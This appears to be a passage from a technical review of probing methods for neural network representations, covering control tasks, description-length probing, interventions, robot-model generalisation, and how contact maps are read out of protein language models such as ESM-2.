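A high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through a prompt. The method got 74.48% of the random tags right, even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task. This seems right, because random tags depend on word identity, and a good representation of a sentence will usually preserve which words are in it.

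*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, overstates what high selectivity shows by treating it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A probe can also look selective because it relies on a surface cue that happens to go with the real labels. Random labels break the link between the labels and everything else, including that cue, so the probe will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

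One remedy is to build the suspected cue into the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the hidden states a model produces while writing out its reasoning. The probes predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state is. The paper therefore trains a control probe on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so that the control can use position but nothing else. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. This kind of control only tests for cues that researchers already suspect.

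Regression probes can have controls too. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trains a control probe on shuffled target values and reports one minus the ratio of the real probe's error to the control's. If the real probe's error is 20 km and the control's is 100 km, the result is 0.8.

### Untrained networks and description length

Another check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so the probe's score must come from the inputs, the architecture and the probe itself. For Othello-GPT, the probe's error was 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on the random one. The results are less clear for language. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe still got 96.3% of the tags right, almost as many as on ELMo's trained second layer.

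The second layer may still have learned something about parts of speech. Its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied more heavily on word identity when the network was untrained. Probes can therefore reach the same accuracy using different information. On the harder task of finding which word each word attaches to, a simple probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

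Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and a shared probe can help. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, which is about 0.15 bits at $p=0.9$ and 5.5 bits for a uniform guess among 45 tags.

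In the online version, Alice sends a small first block of labels at the blind-guess price. She and Bob train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and continue until Bob has the full set. The total cost is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{k=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_k}\!\left(y_{t_k+1:t_{k+1}}\mid h_{t_k+1:t_{k+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_k$ is the number that Bob has after block $k$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_k$ is the probe trained on the first $t_k$. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, most labels are cheap to send. Memorising a random list is expensive, because no earlier example helps with a word that has not come up yet.

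On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real tags. Across ten probe settings for this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Another version of the method, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On a second part-of-speech dataset, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the untrained one.

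Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The method reveals laborious memorisation and reduces the need to choose the probe's size by hand, but it can't distinguish the intended property from a surface cue that is just as easy to learn, because both give short codes.

### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

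None of these checks shows that the information affects the network's output. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared syntax probes with behaviour in 32 language models. They measured behaviour by how often each model gave the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Structural-probe accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. They also checked whether the probe found the link that mattered most for each sentence pair, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's on the same pair only 40–60% of the time. These results are a good reason not to treat a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability. They don't prove that any particular model doesn't use the syntax in its activations, since a comparison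 across models can miss what happens inside each one.

An intervention tests use more directly. Suppose a linear probe gives a positive score $w^\top h+b$ when the subject of a sentence is plural and a negative score when it is singular. The smallest edit that reverses the score is

$$h'=h-\frac{2(w^\top h+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

since multiplying by $w^\top$ and adding $b$ now gives $-(w^\top h+b)$. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h'$, lets the remaining layers run, and looks at the new prediction. After "The keys to the cabinet", the edit should make "is" more likely than "are". Edits of the same size in random directions should not have this effect, and predictions that don't depend on the subject's number should stay about the same.

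If all of this holds, something along the direction $w$ affects the output, so the probe did not merely extract information the network ignores. But the direction may not represent the property the researcher had in mind. Suppose one activation encodes the number of the subject and another encodes the number of the nearest noun. If the two always agree in the probe's training sentences, a probe fits equally well whether it reads one activation, the other, or their average. Editing along the average changes both activations, so a network that chooses its verb by the nearest noun would respond as the researcher expected. To detect this, the researcher can use sentences in which the two nouns differ in number and edit one activation at a time.

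A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The network might hold a second copy of the information at another position, or the edit might produce a vector unlike any the later layers received in training.

### Three scores for an unfamiliar input

Diego-Simón and colleagues cite *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* as evidence that syntactic probes do not generalise to Jabberwocky sentences, which keep English grammar but replace familiar words with invented ones. There are at least two explanations. The language models may not encode the syntax of such sentences, or they may encode it in a form that a probe trained on ordinary sentences can't read. A second probe, trained on the unfamiliar inputs themselves, helps to tell these apart. The full test needs three scores, each on held-out data:

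| Train and test on familiar inputs | Train on familiar, test on unfamiliar | Train and test on unfamiliar inputs | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The same encoding carries over |
| High | Low | High | The information is present but encoded differently |
| High | Low | Low | The information is lost, or this kind of probe can't reach it |

The middle score alone can't distinguish the last two rows. Suppose a probe estimates the height of a robot's gripper, and the true heights have a standard deviation of 5 cm. On unfamiliar images, the activations all shift in the same way, making every estimate 10 cm too high. The probe's $R^2$ is then $1-10^2/5^2=-3$, far worse than predicting the average. But the activations still contain all the information about height, so a new probe can reach an $R^2$ of 1 by subtracting 10 cm. If the activations had stopped depending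 on height, the old probe could also have scored −3, but no new probe could do better than predicting the average, which scores about 0.

A low score from the new probe is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. As Garg noted, the unfamiliar inputs themselves may contain less information. The new probe may also have had fewer examples to learn from. $R^2$ also depends on how much the target varies. A typical error of 2 cm gives an $R^2$ of 0.84 if the heights have a standard deviation of 5 cm, but 0 if the standard deviation is 2 cm. Researchers therefore need to train both probes on the same amount of data and report the error in the target's units as well as $R^2$.

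A high score from the new probe doesn't prove that the information is present in the activations, because the probe could have learned the task from its new labels. It therefore needs the same controls as the old probe. Even if the information is present, the network may be unable to use it. Its later layers, like the old probe, were trained on activations from familiar inputs. Unlike the new probe, they have not been trained on activations from the unfamiliar ones.

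### A robot in altered scenes

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They trained it on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. In each of four sets, Pi0 learned ten tasks one after another, with saved examples of earlier tasks mixed into the training data. For unfamiliar inputs they used LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the tasks but changes the conditions in seven ways, including the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction.

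On the original scenes, Pi0 forgot almost nothing. Learning later tasks lowered its success on earlier ones by an average of 2.6 percentage points in one set, and success rose slightly in the other three. In the altered scenes, the average drop was between 16 and 48 points, depending on the set. These drops were in addition to a gap of 25 to 38 points between the original and altered scenes just after Pi0 had learned a task.

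Ruiz and colleagues then trained linear regressions on the frozen activations to predict the 3D positions of the gripper and of the object the robot had to handle. They took activations from the part of the model that combines images with text and from the part that produces movements. Predicting the object's position is the better test, because Pi0 receives the arm's state as an input but has to infer where the object is from the images. They kept all the frames of an episode together when they divided the data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting them between the training and test sets would make the test too easy.

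The probe trained on original scenes and tested on altered ones had the lowest of the three scores in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object, its median $R^2$ was −1.32 on the combined image and text activations and −3.33 on the movement activations, which is much worse than guessing the average position. Probes trained on the altered scenes usually did better, but not as well as probes did on the original scenes.

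Ruiz and colleagues interpret this as misalignment, with the information still mostly accessible. The recovery supports misalignment, since retraining could hardly have helped if the activations for the altered scenes held no trace of the positions. "Mostly" is harder to justify, because the count of how often the old probe came last shows that retraining helped, but not by how much. The remaining gap could reflect lost information, an encoding that a linear probe can't read, or too little data, as some combinations of task and change had ten scenes or fewer.

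Other measurements also point to the model's internal representations. In the two easier sets of tasks, the model still succeeded in altered scenes on much the same tasks and at much the same stages of training whatever the change was, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82 between types of change. If the model had struggled only with new camera angles, those would have shown a separate pattern. The vision part of the network drifted little in the original scenes and only slightly more in the altered ones. The gap between the two was largest in the part that produces movements, though the measurements there were also the noisiest.

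These results come from one model and one training run, without interventions, so it is unclear whether the changed encoding caused the failures. One test would be to map the activations from altered scenes back to their familiar form and see whether the robot succeeds again.

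## Reading protein contacts from models trained only on sequences

Proteins are a useful test case because their hidden structure is physical, and laboratories have measured it independently for many of them. Simple statistical methods can also recover much of this structure from sequences alone, which provides a baseline for neural networks.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, each with its own letter. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, so two amino acids far apart along the chain can end up side by side. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) counts two amino acids as in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. A contact map for a chain of $L$ amino acids is an $L\times L$ table with a 1 for each pair in contact and a 0 for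 every other pair. Researchers are most interested in long-range contacts, usually those at least 24 positions apart, because they are the most informative about the protein's overall shape.

### How evolution leaves a trace of contacts

Suppose position 40 of a protein holds lysine, which has a positive charge, and touches position 210, which holds the negatively charged aspartate. The attraction between them helps hold the fold together. If a mutation puts a negative amino acid at position 40, the two repel and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that puts a positive amino acid at position 210 would repair the damage. Over a long period, both matched arrangements survive and mismatched ones are rare, and this correlated change at two positions is called coevolution.

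To detect contacts, researchers collect related proteins from many species and arrange them in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each protein and one column for each position. Proteins gain and lose amino acids as they evolve, so an alignment program inserts gaps to keep corresponding positions in the same column. Two columns that vary together may indicate a contact between those positions.

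But correlation alone doesn't reliably show which positions touch, because it spreads through chains of contacts. If position 1 touches position 2, and position 2 touches position 3, then positions 1 and 3 will also vary together, even if they don't touch. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues, 2011) describes the ability to separate direct from indirect correlations as crucial to inferring contacts.

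A simplified example shows how to separate them. Let each of three positions hold a number with variance 1 instead of a letter. Positions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do positions 2 and 3, and position 1 affects position 3 only through position 2. The correlation between positions 1 and 3 is then $0.8^2=0.64$, higher than that of a real but weaker contact with a correlation of 0.5. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

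$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.64\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.64&0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2.78&-2.22&0\\-2.22&4.56&-2.22\\0&-2.22&2.78\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse covariance matrix has a zero for positions 1 and 3. For Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, a zero means that the two variables are independent once all the others are known (*Unsupervised and Supervised Structure Learning for Protein Contact Prediction*, 2020). Here, once we know position 2, also knowing position 1 doesn't help us predict position 3.

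### From an alignment to a contact map

Real alignments contain letters, so the method first turns each amino acid into 20 numbers, with a 1 for the kind that is present and a 0 for the other 19. This is one-hot encoding. An alignment of $N$ proteins with $L$ positions becomes a table with $N$ rows and $20L$ columns. The covariance between amino acid $a$ at position $i$ and amino acid $b$ at position $j$ is

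$$C[i,a,j,b]=f_{ij}(a,b)-f_i(a)\,f_j(b)$$

where $f_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of proteins that have both, and $f_i(a)$ and $f_j(b)$ are the shares that have each one. The covariance is positive if the two amino acids occur together more often than they would by chance.

This matrix usually has no inverse, a problem that *Protein Contact Prediction by Integrating Joint Evolutionary Coupling Analysis and Supervised Learning* (2013) also describes. At a position without gaps, the 20 numbers always add up to one, so any 19 of them determine the last. Many alignments also have fewer proteins than columns. The usual remedy is regularisation, which here means adding a small number to the diagonal before inverting. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, use the formula

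$$W=-\left(C+\frac{4.5}{\sqrt N}\,I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The added number is 0.142 for 1,000 proteins and 0.045 for 10,000, so larger alignments need less correction. The minus sign gives a positive coupling to amino acids that favour each other. Regularisation makes the separation less clean. Adding 0.1 to the diagonal in the three-position example gives couplings of 1.26 for the two real contacts and 0.22 for the indirect pair, which is no longer zero but is still much smaller.

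Each pair of positions now has 400 couplings, one for each combination of amino acids. The Frobenius norm combines them into one score:

$$F_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20}W[i,a,j,b]^2}$$

Squaring removes the signs, so both favoured and avoided combinations raise the score.

Some positions score highly with almost every other position, either because they vary a lot or because whole branches of the family inherited the same letters from a common ancestor. Average product correction subtracts this background:

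$$F^{\text{APC}}_{ij}=F_{ij}-\frac{F_{i\cdot}\,F_{\cdot j}}{F_{\cdot\cdot}}$$

where $F_{i\cdot}$ is the sum of row $i$, $F_{\cdot j}$ is the sum of column $j$, and $F_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the sum of the whole table. Suppose the whole table adds up to 1,000. A pair with a score of 0.9 and sums of 30 and 20 has a background of 0.6, which leaves 0.3. A pair with a score of only 0.6 and sums of 15 and 10 has a background of 0.15, which leaves 0.45 and moves it ahead.

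Researchers rank the pairs by corrected score and compare the top of the ranking with the measured structure. Precision at $L/2$ is the share of the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs that are true contacts. A protein of 300 amino acids has 37,950 pairs more than 24 positions apart, and the measure covers only the top 150 of them. It doesn't show how many true contacts rank lower.

Treating letters as Gaussian numbers is an approximation. A Potts model, also known as a Markov random field, treats them as categories. It predicts the amino acid at position $i$ from all the others in the same protein:

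$$p(x_i=a\mid x_{\text{others}})=\frac{\exp\bigl(V_{ia}+\sum_{j\ne i}W[i,a,j,x_j]\bigr)}{\sum_{c}\exp\bigl(V_{ic}+\sum_{j\ne i}W[i,c,j,x_j]\bigr)}$$

where $V_{ia}$ is the general preference for $a$ at position $i$. The couplings $W$ have the same form as before, and the same norm and correction turn them into a contact map.

The approximation seems to reduce performance little. Zhang and colleagues took their formula from *Unified framework for modeling multivariate distributions in biological sequences* (Dauparas, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which found that it performed about as well as fitting a Potts model and needed far less computation. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) also found that a Gaussian model was at least as accurate as a common approximation to the Potts model.

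Morcos and colleagues found that strong couplings can come not only from contacts within one folded chain, but also from alternative shapes of the same protein, positions that bind the same small molecule, and contacts between separate copies of a protein. Some apparent errors in a contact map therefore reflect real relationships between positions.

### Contacts in attention maps

A protein language model trained by masked prediction has nearly the same task as a Potts model, since both predict hidden amino acids from visible ones. But a Potts model is fitted to an alignment of one protein family, while a single language model is trained on unaligned sequences and covers all the families in its training data. At test time, the language model receives only one protein. If that protein's contact map can be recovered from the model, the information about which positions depend on each other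 must come from what the model learned in training.

Attention heads are a natural place to look for contacts because each head computes a weight for every pair of positions. Vig and colleagues measured how often a weight above 0.3 linked two amino acids in contact in five protein models. For the best head in each model, the share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, while only 1.3% of all pairs in the data were contacts. A head that favoured nearby positions would also beat that baseline, though hardly by so much. Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative, since it doesn't test whether the models' predictions depend on these heads.

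Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, turned this observation into a contact predictor. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 650 million parameters and 660 attention heads. They ran a protein through it once and saved the attention map of every head. The weight from $i$ to $j$ can differ from the weight from $j$ to $i$, but a contact has no direction, so they made each map symmetric and then applied average product correction. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression

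$$p(\text{contact}_{ij})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\beta_0-\sum_{h=1}^{660}\beta_h\tilde A^{(h)}_{ij}\bigr)}$$

where $\tilde A^{(h)}$ is the corrected map of head $h$. The regression uses the same weights $\beta_h$ for every pair in every protein. A penalty on large weights drove most of them to zero and left 102 heads in use.

Twenty proteins with known structures were enough to fit the regression. On 14,842 other proteins, its long-range precision at $L/2$ was 53.3%. Gremlin, a standard program for fitting Potts models, reached 43.1% with alignments built from ESM-1b's training data and 52.2% with larger alignments.

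Rao and colleagues' other tests make it unlikely that the regression learned the task from its labels, which is a risk with any probe. A regression fitted on a single protein still reached 50.6%, although the result varied a lot with the choice of protein. They also fitted the regression without any structures, using Gremlin's strongest couplings in 20 alignments as contact labels, and it reached 51.3%. A regression fitted on 20 known structures reached only 16.7% with a small six-layer model, so the regression can't make up for a network that hasn't learned the contacts.

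Contact precision also rose during training as the models became better at predicting hidden amino acids. One would expect this if knowing which positions depend on each other helps prediction.

### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang and colleagues wanted to read contacts from a model without using any known structures. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, changes the model's input and measures the effect on its output. They applied it to ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b.

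Let $f(x)[j,b]$ be the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$ when the input is the protein $x$. These scores, called logits, are what the softmax turns into probabilities. Let $x^{i\to a}$ be the same protein with amino acid $a$ at position $i$. The categorical Jacobian is

$$J[i,a,j,b]=f(x^{i\to a})[j,b]-f(x)[j,b]$$

The researcher changes position $i$ to amino acid $a$, then reads the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$. In the earlier example, $J[40,\text{glutamate},210,\text{lysine}]$ is the change in the score for lysine at position 210 when a negatively charged glutamate replaces the lysine at position 40. If the model has learned that these positions carry opposite charges, this entry should be positive, and the entry for aspartate at position 210 should be negative.

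For a protein of 300 amino acids, the table has $300\times20\times300\times20$ entries, or 36 million. Filling it takes 5,701 runs of the model, one on the original protein and 19 for each position. Zhang and colleagues then centre the values by subtracting averages, make the table symmetric, and apply the same Frobenius norm and average product correction as for the classical couplings.

They note that the same procedure applied to a Potts model returns its couplings. In a Potts model, the logit for $b$ at position $j$ is $V_{jb}$ plus one coupling for each other position. Changing position $i$ from $x_i$ to $a$ replaces just one of those couplings, so

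$$J[i,a,j,b]=W[i,a,j,b]-W[i,x_i,j,b]$$

The last term is the same for every $a$, so subtracting the average over $a$ removes it and leaves $W$, centred in the same way. We can therefore compare a language model's Jacobian with classical couplings entry by entry.

However, ESM-2's Jacobian describes one protein, whereas a Potts model's $W$ describes a whole family. In a Potts model, a small nudge to the one-hot numbers also gives the same couplings as a full replacement, after scaling. In ESM-2, small nudges didn't shift the output enough. The contact maps improved with larger nudges and were best when Zhang and colleagues replaced the amino acid completely.

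On 1,431 proteins, the mean long-range precision at $L/2$ was 0.67 for the inverse covariance method and 0.80 for the Jacobian of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters. ESM-2's supervised contact head, a small predictor trained on attention maps and known structures, reached 0.87. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that is about 100, 120 and 130 correct pairs out of the top 150.

The Jacobian's lead over the classical method is impressive because every protein in the benchmark had an alignment of more than 1,000 sequences, which favours the classical method. The contact head's further lead is harder to interpret. Known structures may help the head weight the evidence better, or the attention maps may contain information about contacts that has little effect on the model's output.

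The Jacobian also has an advantage over attention maps as evidence because it measures changes in the model's predictions. Any dependence it finds is therefore one the model uses, at least for the protein being tested. But a dependence between amino acids at two positions doesn't show that the model represents distances in space, since coevolution statistics alone could produce the same contact map.

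### How closely the weights match

Two methods can predict the same contacts but differ on which amino acids suit each other at those positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the individual weights. For each protein, they took the $L$ pairs of positions with the strongest classical scores, collected all 400 weights for each pair from both methods, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values and is 1 when the order is identical. Many classical weights are close to zero and carry little information, so they repeated the calculation with different cutoffs for excluding them.

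The correlation was 0.61 for RL29, a ribosomal protein. Across the 1,431 proteins, the match generally improved as model size increased from 8 million to 150 million parameters, then stayed roughly level up to 3 billion.

A correlation of 0.61 is substantial but far from perfect, and it comes from one illustrative protein, RL29. We should expect some disagreement, because the classical weights are estimates from a limited number of sequences. If an amino acid never occurs at a position in the alignment, the classical method can't estimate its couplings, whereas ESM-2 gives a value for every combination. Those extra values could be useful generalisations from other families or just guesses, and we can't tell which from the correlation. The comparison also covers only the pairs that the classical method ranked highest, so it provides little evidence about the contacts that only the Jacobian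 found.

### An average of ten heads

The Jacobian needs thousands of runs for each protein. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, argues that most of this work is unnecessary. The method scores each attention head separately by its precision at $L/2$ on ten proteins with known structures, keeps the ten best heads, and averages their corrected maps:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\tilde A^{(k)}_{ij}$$

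After this selection, each new protein needs one run and no fitted weights.

On 200 of Zhang and colleagues' proteins, averaging the contact heads scored 0.762 for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, compared with 0.733 for the Jacobian and 0.678 for the best single head. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the average scored 0.790 and the Jacobian 0.742, and the average was typically about 1,600 times faster than the Jacobian. On the smallest version, with 8 million parameters, the Jacobian scored 0.234 and the average 0.211, because that model has one dominant contact head and averaging in weaker ones dilutes it.

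Supervision here is better measured by how much the labels can change than by the number of proteins, since just ten proteins of 300 amino acids contain about 380,000 labelled long-range pairs. The labels only decide which ten of the 660 heads to keep, a choice that takes about 72 bits to write down. That is much too little to store the contact map of even one large protein, let alone rules for predicting new ones. The choice is also stable, as three labelled proteins usually selected almost the same ten heads as 50 did, with no loss of precision on other proteins.

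Thorstenson concludes that the Jacobian reconstructs what the model already represents in its attention maps. In support, adding the Jacobian's scores to the average of the heads didn't reliably improve on that average alone. But the heads are selected for matching known contacts, whether or not the model's predictions depend on them, while the Jacobian uses no structural labels and measures an effect on predictions. Switching off the ten heads and checking whether the Jacobian's contact map disappears would test whether the two reflect the same computation.

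Evidence is mixed on whether plain averaging works as well as regression. Thorstenson cites Rao and colleagues as finding that the average was better, but for ESM-1b, Rao and colleagues report 49.4% for the average of the top ten heads and 53.3% for the regression. Thorstenson found no detectable difference when both methods were given the same 50 labelled proteins, but tested them on only 29 proteins.

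### Why the scores can't be lined up directly

The studies define a contact differently, and they also give their readouts different amounts of structural information:

| Readout | Known structures used | Maximum distance for a contact | Minimum separation in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse covariance, as used by Zhang and colleagues | None, but needs an alignment | 10 Å | More than 24 |
| Regression on attention maps, Rao and colleagues | 20 proteins in the main test | 8 Å | At least 24 |
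| Categorical Jacobian, Zhang and colleagues | None | 10 Å | More than 24 |
| Average of ten heads, Thorstenson | 10 proteins | 8 Å | At least 24 |

The same ranking scores higher with a limit of 10 Å than with 8 Å because more pairs count as contacts. This may explain much of the difference between the 0.80 that the Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 scored in Zhang and colleagues' tests and the 0.742 it scored in Thorstenson's, though Thorstenson's sample was also smaller. Thorstenson's account of the earlier results also differs from the journal paper. It gives 0.61 for inverse covariance instead of 0.67, and attributes the 0.80 to the 650-million-parameter model instead of the 3-billion-parameter one.

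The choice of proteins matters at least as much. An average of ten attention heads from ESM-1b scored 0.49 in Rao and colleagues' tests and 0.66 in Thorstenson's, with the same distance limit and minimum separation. The two studies selected the heads differently, but they also tested different proteins. Thorstenson's came from Zhang and colleagues' set, where every protein has many known relatives. The most reliable comparisons are therefore between readouts tested on the same proteins with the same definition of a contact.

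Some apparent errors also depend on how a contact is defined. Rao and colleagues found that most of the false contacts ESM-1b predicted were within a few positions of a true one. In one exception they examined, the protein works as a pair of identical copies, and the model had detected contacts between the copies.

### Two models that read from left to right

All the ESM models predict a masked amino acid from those on both sides of it. Thorstenson also tested two versions of ProGen2, which predicts each amino acid from the earlier ones only. For these models, the Jacobian measured how far a change at position $i$ moved the hidden vector at position $j$, instead of how much it changed the logits. On the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, this version is about as precise as the original (0.732 against 0.733).

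On the larger ProGen2 model, with about 6.4 billion parameters, the scores were only 0.056 for the hidden-vector Jacobian, 0.112 for the average of ten heads, and 0.193 for the best single head. On a smaller version with about 2.7 billion parameters, tested on 50 proteins, all three scores were below 0.04.

This is surprising at first, because a model that predicts the next amino acid should also benefit from coevolution. If positions 40 and 210 touch, the amino acid at position 40 helps predict the one at position 210. Thorstenson suggests that training with context from both sides may be important for contacts to appear in attention maps. One of Vig and colleagues' models fits this idea. It predicts amino acids one after another but learns to use context from both sides, and 44.5% of the strong weights in its best head linked amino acids in contact.

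The tests don't establish that one-sided context is the cause, because ProGen2 also differs from the other models in architecture, training data and size, and both versions come from the same family. Thorstenson acknowledges these confounds and suggests training ProGen2's architecture by masked prediction as a cleaner test. Thorstenson also argues that the smaller version's worse scores rule out an effect of scale, but those scores seem to fit at least as well with the view that left-to-right models need to be larger before contacts become readable.

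Alternatively, ProGen2 may encode contacts in a way that these readouts miss. A probe trained on its hidden vectors might still find them. For example, a left-to-right model uses the vector at position 209 to predict position 210, so a contact between positions 40 and 210 could show up in the map at 40 and 209. But neighbours of a contact often touch as well, so a shift of one position probably wouldn't explain the whole drop.

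## How protein models compute contacts

Contact maps read out of ESM-2 match measured structures well, but that doesn't show how the network computes contacts from a sequence. Zhang and colleagues compare three hypotheses. ESM-2 may have learned the physics of folding, so that it can use the chemistry of a chain to predict which parts will end up together. It may have stored a separate set of couplings for each protein family or fold, and use the sequence to find the right set. Or it may have stored couplings for pairs of short segments, which can occur in many families.

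The hypotheses predict different results on unfamiliar proteins. Physics applies to any chain, even one with no known relatives, while stored families don't help with a protein from a new family. Stored segment pairs may help, since a new protein can contain familiar segments in a new combination. Some unfamiliar inputs don't distinguish the hypotheses, though. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) reports a failure under relabeling that a physical model would share, because each letter stands for a particular chemical.

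Earlier studies had found that ESM-2 is more accurate on proteins with many relatives in its training data. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that ESM-2 uses physics, because physics works the same way however many relatives a protein has. The correlation is good evidence that ESM-2 doesn't rely on physics alone, but a network could learn some physics and still do better on families that appeared often in its training data.

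### Variants with a piece missing

Cells can splice the RNA from one gene in different ways, producing several versions of a protein. Some versions lack part of a region that normally folds as a unit. Zhang and colleagues took 18 of these incomplete versions from earlier work and predicted their structures with three programs. ESMFold and OmegaFold use protein language models (ESM-2 for ESMFold) and need only a single sequence, while AlphaFold2 also needs an alignment of related proteins.

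One variant of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the full protein's helices. AlphaFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold all gave the rest of the chain almost exactly the shape it has in the full protein. Their average deviations were 0.49 Å, 0.81 Å and 1.01 Å respectively, all less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. But in the full protein, the two missing helices fill a cleft lined with hydrophobic (water-avoiding) amino acids. The predicted structures leave that cleft open to water, which makes them physically improbable. For most of the 18 variants, the programs likewise predicted a shape close to the full protein's, with fairly high confidence and more exposed hydrophobic surface.

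Both lookup hypotheses predict this error, because deleting two helices leaves the other segments unchanged, so they still match whatever the model has stored about them. A program that correctly accounted for how exposing hydrophobic amino acids destabilizes a fold should have predicted an unfolded chain or a different shape.

However, no experimental structures of these variants were available, so the claim that the predictions are wrong rests on chemical plausibility. AlphaFold2 makes the same error without a protein language model, so the cause may be something that all three programs share. All three were trained on experimentally solved structures, mostly of proteins that fold. This training gives a program little basis for predicting an unfolded chain, whatever its language model has learned.

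### Revealing a protein a few amino acids at a time

Zhang and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two kinds of lookup with the spliced variants, so they used masking. They chose pairs of 11-amino-acid segments between which ESM-2's contact head predicted many contacts. They masked the rest of the protein, then revealed either the neighbours on the outer side of each segment, random positions anywhere, or random positions at least 30 amino acids from the segments. They also masked the start and end tokens, because these distinguish a complete protein from a fragment. Their recovery score compares the contact probabilities with those for the full sequence, and they counted a contact as recovered when the score passed 0.5.

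If ESM-2 identifies the whole fold first, revealing random positions across the protein should help about as much as revealing the same number of neighbouring positions. If it matches local segments, the neighbours should help more. Revealing neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing random positions for segments close together in the chain, and about 2.5 times as effective for segments further apart.

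| Distance between segment centres | Pairs tested | Neighbours on each side for half the pairs to recover | Share of recovered pairs with a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,022 | About 16 | 82% |
| 50–100 | 1,273 | 22 | 76% |
| More than 100 | 304 | 30 | 64% |

With 30 neighbours on each side, only 82 amino acids are visible, in proteins of 200 to 600.

ESM-2 often recovered contacts abruptly as more neighbours were revealed. SusD, a protein that binds starch, has two touching helices centred at positions 225 and 421. ESM-2 predicted no contact between the helices with 13 neighbours revealed on each side, but recovered the contact completely with 14. In the table, a jump is an increase of more than 0.5 in the recovery score when one more neighbour is revealed on each side.

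A Potts model can't behave like this, because its couplings are fixed for the whole family. ESM-2 receives no family label, so it has to infer from the visible sequence which couplings apply. The jumps suggest that this inference works like a match that either succeeds or fails. Zhang and colleagues represent the idea roughly as

$$P(\text{contact}_{ab}\mid x_{a-s},\dots,x_{a+s},\;x_{b-s},\dots,x_{b+s})$$

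where $s$ depends on the motif, or recognisable local pattern, that contains the contact. About 90% of the jumps had happened by the time 85 to 94 amino acids were visible in total. The true requirement may be smaller, because the experiment revealed neighbours only on the outer sides.

These results favour the segment-pair explanation, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous stretch of sequence might also have been enough to identify the whole protein. ESM-2 sometimes predicted contacts in parts that were still masked. They think this happened because some motifs are larger than the visible stretch, but the model could also have recognised the whole fold.

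The comparison with random positions is also less decisive than it looks. If 32 random positions out of 400 are visible, the chance that two particular neighbours are both visible is less than 1%, so a network that identifies families by short local patterns would also do badly with random positions. Training hid only about 15% of each protein, while these tests hid most of it, so some failures may come from the heavy masking itself. The firmest conclusion is that ESM-2 can predict a contact when part of the fold is hidden.

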